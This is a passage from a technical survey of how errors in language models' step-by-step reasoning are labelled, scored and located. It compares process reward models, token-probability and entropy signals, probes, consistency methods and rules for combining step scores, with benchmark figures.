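| 4. 65 ÷ 5 = 13 | no label | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5. 5 × 13 + 35 = 100, not 90, so 55 pens are left | no label | wrong | right | right |
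| 6. 55 ÷ 5 = 11 | no label | wrong | right | right |

Under the strict rule, a verifier learns to reject both the repair and the right answer. If the labels stop at step 3, it never learns from a repair. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, does not automatically count a step as wrong because an earlier one was. But this approach can approve step 4, even though that step takes the solution further from the right answer.

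The last column follows two rules from Yang and colleagues. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying a new approach (error propagation), and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach (error cessation). *VersaPRM* (2025) had already allowed a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

Yang and colleagues had o1 apply these rules to long chains and trained a 7B verifier on 1.7 million samples. On their own test set, it reached a step-level F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best earlier verifier. (This F1 combines precision and recall over all steps, unlike ProcessBench's first-error F1.) The comparison favours the new verifier, because o1 also helped label the test set. When the verifiers chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the new one reached 81.6 per cent accuracy and the best earlier one 77.8 per cent.

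On MATH500, the new labels seem to help mainly because each solution yields more of them, and the evidence that verifiers need labelled repairs is weak. In a further experiment with a smaller training set, the new labels gave an accuracy of 78.6 per cent when choosing among eight MATH500 solutions. Cutting the labels off at the first error reduced this to 76.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues then added training solutions until the number of labels matched. The first-error version now scored 77.0 per cent with eight solutions to choose from, was slightly ahead of the new labels with 16 and 32, and tied with them at 64. On AIME 2024, the new labels stayed ahead by one or two problems out of 30.

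### Kinds of error

Some errors have an obvious location, while others can be assigned to a step only by convention.

| Kind of error | Example | Step that gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 90 − 35 = 65 | The subtraction |
| Unsupported inference | "The school must already have had 10 pens." | The step that makes the assumption |
| Inherited error | 65 ÷ 5 = 13, after the slip | Depends on the convention |
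| Missing step | 90 ÷ 5 = 18, ignoring the teachers' pens | The first step that needed the missing one |
| Global error | 100 dollars a month is 25 a week, and 25 a week is 1,300 a year | No single step |

In the global error, the chain first counts four weeks to a month and then 52 weeks to a year. Each is a common approximation, but together they imply a year of 13 months. This error is hard to label in a benchmark that records only one step index per solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions (under 1 per cent) that had a wrong answer but no step the annotators considered wrong, and these could include global errors.

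Labelling rules also differ on missing justifications. ProcessBench counts them as errors only if they affect the solution's validity, whereas *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step as an error even if the step is true. During training, the number of times its verifier flagged a step before ProcessBench's first error rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that this difference explains most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they did not test this.

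Missing conditions are also hard to detect. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14B verifier on PRMBench, which groups errors by type. The verifier scored 80.3 on steps that contradict known facts, but 65.9 on steps that lack a necessary condition.

Sometimes a judge needs to read past an error to locate it. In an analysis by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, a verifier without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2 per cent of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6 per cent. When the verifier could see later steps, the second figure fell to 15.7 per cent, largely because it stopped flagging exploratory steps that later proved useful. Reading the whole chain can therefore improve localisation, but it means errors are flagged later.

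### Scores on locating errors in 2026

In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported an average first-error F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench for their 14B verifier. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 in 2024 when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to find the first error. Guessing does not explain such results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best guess based only on a step's position finds about 20 per cent of first errors, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B finds 52 per cent on GSM8K and 33 per cent on Omni-MATH.

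ProcessBench solutions average only five to nine steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks with longer chains: Hard2Verify, which has 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, and DeltaBench, which also covers science, coding and general reasoning. It reports balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of right steps passed. This measure covers every step, so it is not comparable with first-error F1. Performance on all steps and on first errors can differ widely. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the best model labels 81.6 per cent of steps correctly but locates only 65.8 per cent of first errors.

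The jury consists of several models, or several runs of one model, that independently list a chain's defects. For each defect, the jurors name the steps involved, explain the error, quote the evidence and rate the severity. A step that builds on an error also counts as defective. The jurors then debate their findings under a moderator with access to the discussion but not the problem or the chain. In a version that uses less compute, one model reads everything and consolidates the lists.

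| Judge | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, best single run | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| Jury of three gpt-oss-120b runs, with debate | 82.3 | 61.5 |

The jury of three runs of an open model nearly matched GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Running it on Hard2Verify cost about 12 dollars, against 79 dollars for a single pass by Opus 4.6. Flagging every step that any juror flagged produced most of the gain without debate, and beat debate in two of six juries. Majority voting on each step did much worse, finding 38 to 63 per cent of wrong steps, because the jurors rarely flagged exactly the same steps.

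Wang and colleagues also had a jury of four open models check 1,920 chains that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for problems from AIME 2026. The jury found defects in 372 of the 384 chains with a wrong answer and in 505 of the 1,536 with a right answer. The researchers did not check these findings against human labels, so the 505 may include, in unknown proportions, chains that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, chains that corrected their own mistakes, and false alarms.

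## Scoring a single step

A scorer has to estimate whether a step is right without seeing its label. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to the step's tokens, the model's internal activity, its reply to a question about the step, or other solutions to the same problem. Researchers designed most of these signals for complete answers and later applied them to steps. The signals differ widely in how much computation they require. Token probabilities are already computed when the model writes the chain, whereas comparing a step with 20 other solutions requires generating those solutions too.

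### Token probabilities

Suppose a step consists of the tokens t₁, …, tₘ, and the model gave token tⱼ the probability p(tⱼ) when it wrote it. The average log-probability of the step is

c_log = (1/m) Σⱼ log p(tⱼ)

Dividing by m keeps long steps from scoring low just because they have more tokens. Perplexity, exp(−c_log), contains the same information but ranks steps in the reverse order.

A score based on entropy averages in the same way. If Hⱼ is the entropy at position j, the step's confidence is

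c_H = −(1/m) Σⱼ Hⱼ

Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

c_SC = −(1/m) Σⱼ (1/V) Σᵥ log(V · pⱼ(v))

Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on a few. It weights all tokens equally, so it mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to the thousands of tokens that do not fit. Those tokens hardly affect entropy, which weights each token by its probability.

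All three formulas average over the step, which can hide a short uncertain passage. A step with 19 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.30 has the same average log-probability as a step whose tokens are all at about 0.93. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages over short windows inside the step and keeps only the most uncertain windows, or only those at the step's beginning or end.

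*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such signals show that a model is aware of errors in its own steps. In its framework, AutoMeco, three open models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps, and six training-free signals were used to score each step. The table gives the AUROC of entropy over steps.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
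|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On MinervaMATH, which contains undergraduate and olympiad-level problems, entropy performs close to chance at telling correct steps from wrong ones. A threshold that passes 95 per cent of correct steps also passes between 78 and 99 per cent of wrong ones, depending on the model and dataset. The best alternative, which tracks how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer, has AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.72.

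The step labels in AutoMeco come from a PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so the test measures agreement with that PRM. If the PRM makes more mistakes on harder problems, part of the decline comes from the labels. Ma and colleagues compared their rankings with those from a different test, in which each signal is used to choose one of six sampled solutions. The same signal ranked first in both tests in only one of nine combinations of model and dataset.

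They also tried to improve the signals by letting later steps affect earlier ones. Starting from the last step, the adjustment adds a discounted share of the next step's value to each score sᵢ, then rescales the results within the chain:

Qᵢ = sᵢ + γQᵢ₊₁, ŝᵢ = exp(Qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ)

With the adjustment, AUROC rose in 37 of 54 cases. For entropy on GSM8K, it rose from 0.61 to 0.72 with Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 0.67 to 0.61 with Llama-3-8B. The adjustment needs the finished chain, so it can't flag a step as soon as the model writes it. The rescaled scores also add up to one, so a step in a long chain tends to score lower than an equally good step in a short one.

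Even the direction of a token signal can change between studies. Perplexity ranked correct steps above wrong ones in all nine of Ma and colleagues' combinations. Liu and colleagues tested average log-probability, which gives the same ranking as perplexity, and its AUROC was below 0.5 in eight of nine combinations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, it was 0.25, so a wrong step scored higher than a correct one three times out of four. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and labels, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. A user needs some labelled steps from the same model and task to know whether a high score suggests that a step is correct.

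Reliability may also change along the chain. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that the calibration error of confidence based on token probabilities rises from 0.186 at the start to 0.312 seven steps later. However, the paper compares confidence with whether the final answer is correct, not with labels for the steps.

### Sensitivity to small disturbances

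A low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, as with "So" and "Wait" in the pens chain. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and trades places with Claire, but the model writes that Claire is now left midfielder. It gives the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.77 and the correct word "right" 0.22. A few lines later it begins a sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.25 because "After" and "Now" would work just as well, so token probability would rank "At" as more uncertain than the wrong word "left".

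Wen and colleagues separate the two cases by adding a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. In one noisy run, the probability of "left" falls by 0.077 and that of "At" by only 0.004. A token's score is the variance of its log-probability over several noisy runs. An adversarial version replaces the random noise with a small change chosen to make the whole response less likely, and scores each token by how much its log-probability drops.

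*TokUR*, by Zhang and colleagues, disturbs the model's weights instead and splits the uncertainty at each token into two parts:

H[average distribution] = average H + remainder

The average entropy measures how uncertain the disturbed copies of the model are individually, and the remainder measures how much they disagree. If two copies both give "So" and "Now" a probability of 0.5 each, the total entropy is 0.69 nats and the remainder is zero. If one copy gives 55 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 65 a probability of 0.9, the total is again 0.69 nats, but the remainder is 0.37. Only the second case suggests that the model is unsure of the subtraction.

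Wen and colleagues compared these scores on 300 responses that contained an error. For mathematics, the table gives the share of first wrong steps that each score finds when it flags the most doubtful 10 per cent of a response.

| Score | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, average over the step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy, highest token | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| *TokUR*, highest token | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
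| Random noise on embeddings | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial change to embeddings | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The adversarial score also did best on logic puzzles, where it found between 35 and 42 per cent of first errors. In mathematics, taking the highest token value worked better than averaging, as the hidden-passage example suggests. Still, each score missed more than half of the first errors at this setting. Because every response in this comparison contained an error, it does not show how often the scores would wrongly flag steps in error-free chains.

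### Asking a model about the step

A model can also read a step and judge it. The score known as P(true) comes from the probabilities of the two possible replies to a question such as "Is this step correct?" *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the formula for a complete answer, and the version for a step sᵢ is

c = P(yes | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) / [P(yes | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) + P(no | x, s₁, …, sᵢ)]

Dividing by the sum removes the probability the model gives to any other reply. In tests by Liu and colleagues, P(true) had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 over steps, so it hardly separated the three models' correct steps from their incorrect ones.

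Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities, because the model writes a number. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which asks the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. The prompt and the tests both concern complete answers, but a number that hardly varies could not rank steps either.

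A judge that reasons before it replies may do better, and its verdicts can then have an uncertainty of their own. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, measure this with a quantity called CoT Entropy. The judge writes K short critiques of the same step, each followed by a verdict. Averaging the probability of the verdict "error" over the critiques gives p̄, and CoT Entropy is the entropy of that average:

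p̄ = (1/K) Σₖ p(error | step, critique k)

CoTE = −p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)

CoT Entropy measures the uncertainty in the judge's verdict, not whether the step is correct. It is 0.33 nats both when p̄ is 0.9 and the step is probably wrong, and when p̄ is 0.1 and the step is probably right. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when p̄ is 0.5. A high value therefore means that someone should check the verdict, whether the judge accepted or rejected the step.

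Ye and colleagues had Qwen2-Math-72B judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K, 129 of which people had labelled as errors. With ten critiques per step, CoT Entropy separated the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.680. P(true), computed here by asking the judge about its own verdict, scored 0.329. Reversing the P(true) scores would give 0.671, almost as good as CoT Entropy, but the labels are needed to know that the scores should be reversed.

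Ye and colleagues also split CoT Entropy the way *TokUR* splits token uncertainty. Disagreement between critiques predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as total CoT Entropy did. The judge was weak. It was right on 77 per cent of steps, while approving every step would have been right on 89 per cent. Writing critiques helped it find errors, raising its F1 on them from 0.35 to 0.40, but also led to more false alarms.

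### Probes and uncertainty heads

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and predicts something about the model's output, without changing the model. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe called an uncertainty head to detect wrong steps.

For each token, the head receives the model's scores for the most likely candidates at that position and the attention weights linking the token to the one to three tokens before it. A few transformer layers process these inputs. The head then averages the results over the step and outputs the probability that the step contains an error. It has 9.8 million parameters, while the larger PRMs in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion.

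The training data came from 10,800 PRM800K problems. Qwen3-8B generated three chains for each, about 32,000 in all, and a judge model with access to the reference answer labelled every step. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in one version and Qwen3-8B in the other. Neither version needs human labels or rollouts.

DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps. It agreed with people on 95 per cent of the PRM800K steps used to check it, and on 87 to 99 per cent of those in the other datasets. The table gives the AUCPR for detecting wrong steps by Qwen3-8B. Random scores get an AUCPR equal to the share of wrong steps.

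| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and question answering | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(true) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Self-certainty | 0.156 | 0.401 | 0.309 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 0.281 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
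| Uncertainty head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 | 0.551 |

Semantic entropy samples ten alternatives for each step and measures how much their meanings differ. It takes far more computation than self-certainty and performs only slightly better. The trained heads do much better than any untrained signal, including on tasks outside their mathematical training data.

The heads score below the strongest PRMs in mathematics and slightly above them elsewhere. Their lead outside mathematics comes from planning tasks such as scheduling trips and meetings, where about half of all steps are wrong. In question answering, they lead narrowly on one dataset, but a PRM beats them by 0.52 to 0.40 on the other. Ni and colleagues' claim that the heads match or exceed PRMs up to 810 times larger is therefore true of many PRMs, but not of the best ones in mathematics.

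A PRM takes the text as input, while a head takes the model's internal state, so the two may catch different errors. A simple combination of the DeepSeek-R1 head and a PRM trained on PRM800K reached an AUCPR of 0.674 on GSM8K, compared with 0.613 for the PRM alone.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They tested whether several probes could find the step at which long chains by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B become unrecoverable. They identified this step by running rollouts from many points in each chain and taking the first point where no more than 10 per cent of rollouts reached the right answer, provided the same was true at every later tested point. This step is not necessarily the first error, because a model can still correct an early mistake.

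A probe trained only on final answers predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only surface features of the text, such as sentence lengths and backtracking frequency, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The researchers also tested whether their probes could locate the fatal step better than a rule that uses only the length of the chain and always picks a late step. No single probe beat this rule. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to predict the fatal step lost or tied in all ten runs, although an average of five such probes beat the rule in one of two versions.

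The answer-level probe was also least useful where locating the faulty step could help most. Among wrong answers from 8B chains, it rated 81 per cent as more likely right than wrong when one step had made the chain unrecoverable, compared with 47 per cent when the chain remained recoverable throughout.

These results do not contradict those of Ni and colleagues. An uncertainty head is trained on a label for every step and separates wrong steps from right ones across many chains. Subhnil and colleagues look for one particular step within a chain, and whether that step is fatal depends partly on what the model would write afterwards. They also merged short paragraphs until each step had at least 400 tokens. But the comparison shows that a good AUROC for answers is weak evidence that a probe can locate a failure.

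### Agreement with other solutions

If a model solves the same problem many times, its correct solutions should share many intermediate results. Liu and colleagues' Stepwise Confidence Attribution scores a step by whether it appears in solutions that reached the right answer. It needs only the text of the solutions, so it also works for closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

The method samples 20 solutions per problem, prompting the model to write each one as a structured list in which every step has a description, a result and the numbers of the steps it depends on. Solutions whose final answers match the reference answer become the anchors. The researchers don't use the rest as anchors because a mistake shared by many of them would otherwise look like sound reasoning.

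Liu and colleagues derive two scores from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what matters for a prediction. If T is the chain, Z a selection of its steps and Y the correctness signal, the aim is to minimise

I(T; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours keeping few steps, and the second favours keeping steps that are informative about correctness. Since it is impractical to solve this directly, both scores approximate it.

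The similarity version, NIBS, needs no training. It compares step sᵢ with every step t of a correct solution S, takes the best match or the average match, and averages over the correct solutions:

cᵢ = average over S of [max or mean over t in S of sim(sᵢ, t)]

Suppose there are three correct solutions to the pens problem. If "7 × 5 = 35" has best matches of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, its score is 0.90. If "90 − 35 = 65" has best matches of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, its score is 0.3.

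The researchers compared two similarity measures: the cosine between sentence embeddings, and an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. On GSM8K, using the best match, the cosine gave AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.53 and the entailment model gave 0.66 to 0.75. A likely reason for the cosine's lower scores is that "90 − 35 = 65" and "90 − 35 = 55" have very similar embeddings although they contradict each other.

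The graph version, GIBS, also considers how steps depend on each other. It represents each solution as a graph whose nodes are results and whose edges are the operations that produce them. For a given solution, an algorithm finds the largest part that its graph has in common with each correct graph. The target mᵢ for a step is the share of correct graphs in which this common part includes the step. A small neural network then learns to output a score pᵢ for each step by minimising

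L = H(p) + λ · CE(p, m)

The cross-entropy CE moves the scores towards the targets, and the entropy H moves each score towards 0 or 1. After training on 2,000 graphs, the network scores a new solution in one pass, without further samples or a reference answer. On GSM8K, this took 0.05 hours, while finding the common parts directly took 19 hours and gave about the same AUROC.

GPT-4o, which saw the reference answer, supplied the step labels for the main test. The table gives AUROC over the steps of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

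| Score | GSM8K | MoreHopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| P(true) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NIBS, entailment, best match | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GIBS | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Across three models and three datasets, GIBS had the highest AUROC in seven of nine combinations. With one model, it improved greatly on entropy on MoreHopQA, from 0.61 to 0.81, but reached only 0.58 on competition mathematics. GIBS scores are also poor probability estimates, with expected calibration errors from 0.18 to 0.41, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the scores as well calibrated.

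On PRM800K, where people labelled the steps and the solutions are ordinary prose, the simpler method, NIBS, reached 0.82 with entailment and average matching, compared with 0.66 for GIBS. The researchers had no dependency graph for these solutions, so they linked each sentence to the next, which left GIBS little structure to learn from.

### Does the lowest score fall on the first error?

An AUROC over all steps can mostly reflect the detection of late errors, which are often easy to spot once a solution has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the MoreHopQA test after removing every wrong step after the first in each chain.

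| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| NIBS, entailment, best match | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GIBS | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

GIBS remains clearly ahead for the DeepSeek model, but for Phi-4-reasoning it only ties with entropy, which requires much less compute. The test also pools steps from many chains, so it does not measure how often the lowest-scoring step in a chain is the one with the error.

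In a small human check, people examined 50 MoreHopQA chains with wrong answers from each of two models and identified the faulty step. The step with the lowest GIBS score matched theirs in 30 of 50 chains for Phi-4-reasoning and 40 of 50 for the DeepSeek model. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be 46 to 72 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning and 67 to 89 per cent for the DeepSeek model. All these chains were known to be wrong, so the check doesn't show how the score performs on chains with no faulty step. Liu and colleagues also gave the scores back to the models to guide a second attempt.

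### Shared mistakes and rare methods

Scoring by agreement assumes that correct solutions resemble each other and that errors do not. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in 1,000 reasoning graphs, where a correct solution typically shared about 80 per cent of its structure with other correct solutions, and an incorrect one shared about 40 per cent.

The pens problem shows two ways the assumption can fail. Suppose 12 of 20 sampled chains miscalculate 90 − 35 as 65 and answer 13. Seven subtract correctly and answer 11. The remaining chain divides first, giving each classroom 90 ÷ 5 = 18 pens, then subtracts each classroom's share of the teachers' pens, 35 ÷ 5 = 7, and also answers 11. Let a step's score be the share of anchor chains that contain it.

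| Step | Anchors: chains with the right answer | Anchors: all chains | Anchors: chains with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 − 35 = 55 (right) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 90 − 35 = 65 (wrong) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 18 − 7 = 11 (right) | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Knowing the right answer protects against the shared slip, but the last step of the unusual method still scores only 0.13. Liu and colleagues argue that a creative step can score high as long as it appears in at least one verified solution. Their formulas do not guarantee this, because both average over all the correct solutions. Taking the maximum instead would raise the unusual method's score, but it would also raise the score of any wrong step in a chain that reached the right answer by luck.

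One test of whether GIBS penalises unusual but correct steps was to count the correct steps among the 20 per cent with the lowest scores. Between 14.8 and 21.6 per cent of these were correct, so roughly one in six was wrongly flagged. This is hard to reconcile with the main results. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, 45 per cent of the steps that remain after removing the lowest fifth are correct. If 21.6 per cent of the removed steps were also correct, the overall share would be about 40 per cent. Yet every score in the comparison leaves at least 43.8 per cent correct, even those that rank steps worse than chance. The two tests may have used different samples, or the 14.8 to 21.6 per cent may be the share of correct steps that GIBS flags, rather than the share of flagged steps that are correct.

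Even solutions with the right answer can share a wrong step. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges sampled solutions into one graph, gives an example from a medical question. The method correctly answers gastroschisis, a defect of the abdominal wall, but an earlier step in the same line of reasoning, supported by six solutions, calls it an omphalocele, a different defect. The paper also shows how common alternative routes are. In a quantum mechanics problem, two calculations both arrive at 1/3, and four solutions state the final step of each.

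Shared mistakes are more dangerous when nobody knows the right answer. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) calls it false consensus when at least 12 of 16 sampled solutions agree on a wrong answer, and finds that how often this happens depends on how the model was trained. According to research summarised in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), detectors based on consistency do worse than chance on errors that a model makes repeatedly. Confident errors also recur across models from different companies, so sampling from a second model as well only partly helps.

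Agreement is even weaker evidence when the samples are not separate attempts. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines methods that ask for an answer at several points along one chain and stop when the replies agree. Those replies share most of their reasoning, so an early mistake affects all the later replies.

Liu and colleagues measured how much worse GIBS performs on MoreHopQA without reference answers. They tried treating the most common answer as correct and, separately, using all 20 solutions as anchors.

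| Anchors | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right answer | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Solutions with the most common answer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| All solutions | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The most common answer is a good substitute for the reference answer with the two stronger models, but not with Llama-3.1-8B. For Phi-4-reasoning, about 80 per cent of the solutions selected using the most common answer matched those selected using the reference answer, compared with about 28 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Without reference answers, the method therefore works least well for models that are often wrong, whose steps most need checking.

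## Turning step scores into a verdict on the chain

A combining rule reduces a chain's step scores to one number. The choice matters because two rules can rank the same chains in opposite orders.

### Four rules applied to two chains

*VersaPRM* considers three simple rules: the minimum, the mean and the score of the last step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead. For step confidences c₁, …, cₙ, the rules are:

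- Minimum: C = min(c₁, …, cₙ)
- Product: C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Mean: C = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n
- Last step: C = cₙ

In an invented example, chain A has five steps, which score 0.99, 0.99, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.92. Chain B has eight steps; the first seven score 0.82 each, and the last scores 0.95.

| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.82 | B |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.24 | A |
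| Mean | 0.86 | 0.84 | A |
| Last step | 0.92 | 0.95 | B |

The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so A loses because of its third step. If the scores are calibrated and errors occur independently, the product is the probability that every step is right, and B loses because its many small chances of error combine to exceed A's single large one. The mean lets A's four good steps offset the bad one. The last-step rule uses only the final score, but that score can still reflect an earlier mistake because the scorer's input includes the earlier steps.

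The product also falls with every added step unless the step scores 1. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a chain of n steps, removes this effect of length. It gives A 0.81 and B 0.84, reversing the product's ranking.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how often these two rules disagree on real solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 32 solutions to each problem, a 7B process reward model from the Qwen family scored the steps, and each rule picked the solution with the highest combined score. The rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy hardly differed, as both rules got 447 answers right on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 the product got 372 and the geometric mean 369. Two rules can therefore have similar final-answer accuracy even when they often select different reasoning.

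Zheng also removed a necessary step from a solution, rescored the shortened copy, and substituted it for another of the 32 solutions. This changed which solution was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven verifiers and two benchmarks, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Omitting a step can raise a solution's product because there are fewer factors to multiply. For the Qwen verifier, though, the difference was only one or two percentage points in the cleanest comparison and rested on 13 problems, too few to rule out chance.

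The best rule also depends on the source of the verifier's training labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step score worked better than the product or the minimum for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the reverse held for verifiers trained on labels from people or a judge model. A rollout label for the last step is almost a label for the answer, and multiplying the last score by earlier ones counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing verifiers often give their lowest score to the final-answer step, in which case the minimum and the last-step rule give the same result.

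### The weakest step or the average

The minimum is the cautious choice only when high scores mean that a step is right. If the scores are error probabilities, as in the definition by Mavi and colleagues, the corresponding rule is the maximum, because

1 − min(c₁, …, cₙ) = max(1 − c₁, …, 1 − cₙ)

The number to report for chain A is 0.60, the error probability of its third step. The minimum error probability, 0.01, describes only the chain's safest step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests the equivalent mistake, taking the maximum correctness score, in a comparison of rules for choosing among sampled solutions. That rule did poorly because one good step cannot make up for errors elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum correctness score, but the paper adopts the minimum on the principle that a single error invalidates a proof.

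That principle works for judging whether the chain contains an error, but less well for judging whether the final answer is wrong, because a model can correct a bad step and still reach the right answer. If a scorer correctly gives "90 − 35 = 65" a score of 0.05, the chain's minimum score stays at 0.05 even after the model fixes the subtraction and correctly answers 11.

A compromise is to average only the most uncertain parts of the chain. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the wooden barrel principle, because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. They applied it to tokens instead of steps. Using chains from Qwen3-32B that averaged more than 7,000 tokens, they compared averages over the whole chain with averages over its 100 most uncertain positions. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the final answer is right,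 with the mathematics problems converted to multiple choice.

| Measure and positions used | GSM8K | MATH | Zebra logic puzzles | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, all | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Log-probability, 100 lowest | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Entropy, all | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Entropy, 100 highest | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The average improves for both measures, but the entropy result on MATH falls from 0.92 to 0.70, so the weakest positions are not always the most informative. Xu and colleagues also report a gain from a trained probe that predicts the final answer at each position. They present this gain as support for the same principle, but the probe version selects the positions where the probe is most certain, which are usually near the end of the chain. The gain shows that a few positions can represent a whole chain, but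 it doesn't show that the weakest positions can. A related method for voting among many sampled chains finds the least confident window of tokens in each.

### How false alarms add up

Comparing the minimum with a threshold is the same as flagging the chain whenever any step falls below that threshold. Each right step is then another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags a right step with probability a, independently of the other steps. It passes one right step with probability 1 − a and passes all n steps of an error-free chain with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so

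P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a step scorer wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps, it flags at least one step in 40 per cent of correct 10-step chains and 87 per cent of correct 40-step chains.

| Right steps in the chain | 5% false flags per step | 1% per step | 0.13% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 12% |

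Solving the formula for a gives the per-step rate that keeps the chain's false-alarm rate at α:

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

For α = 0.05 and n = 40, this is about 0.0013, or one false flag in roughly 780 right steps.

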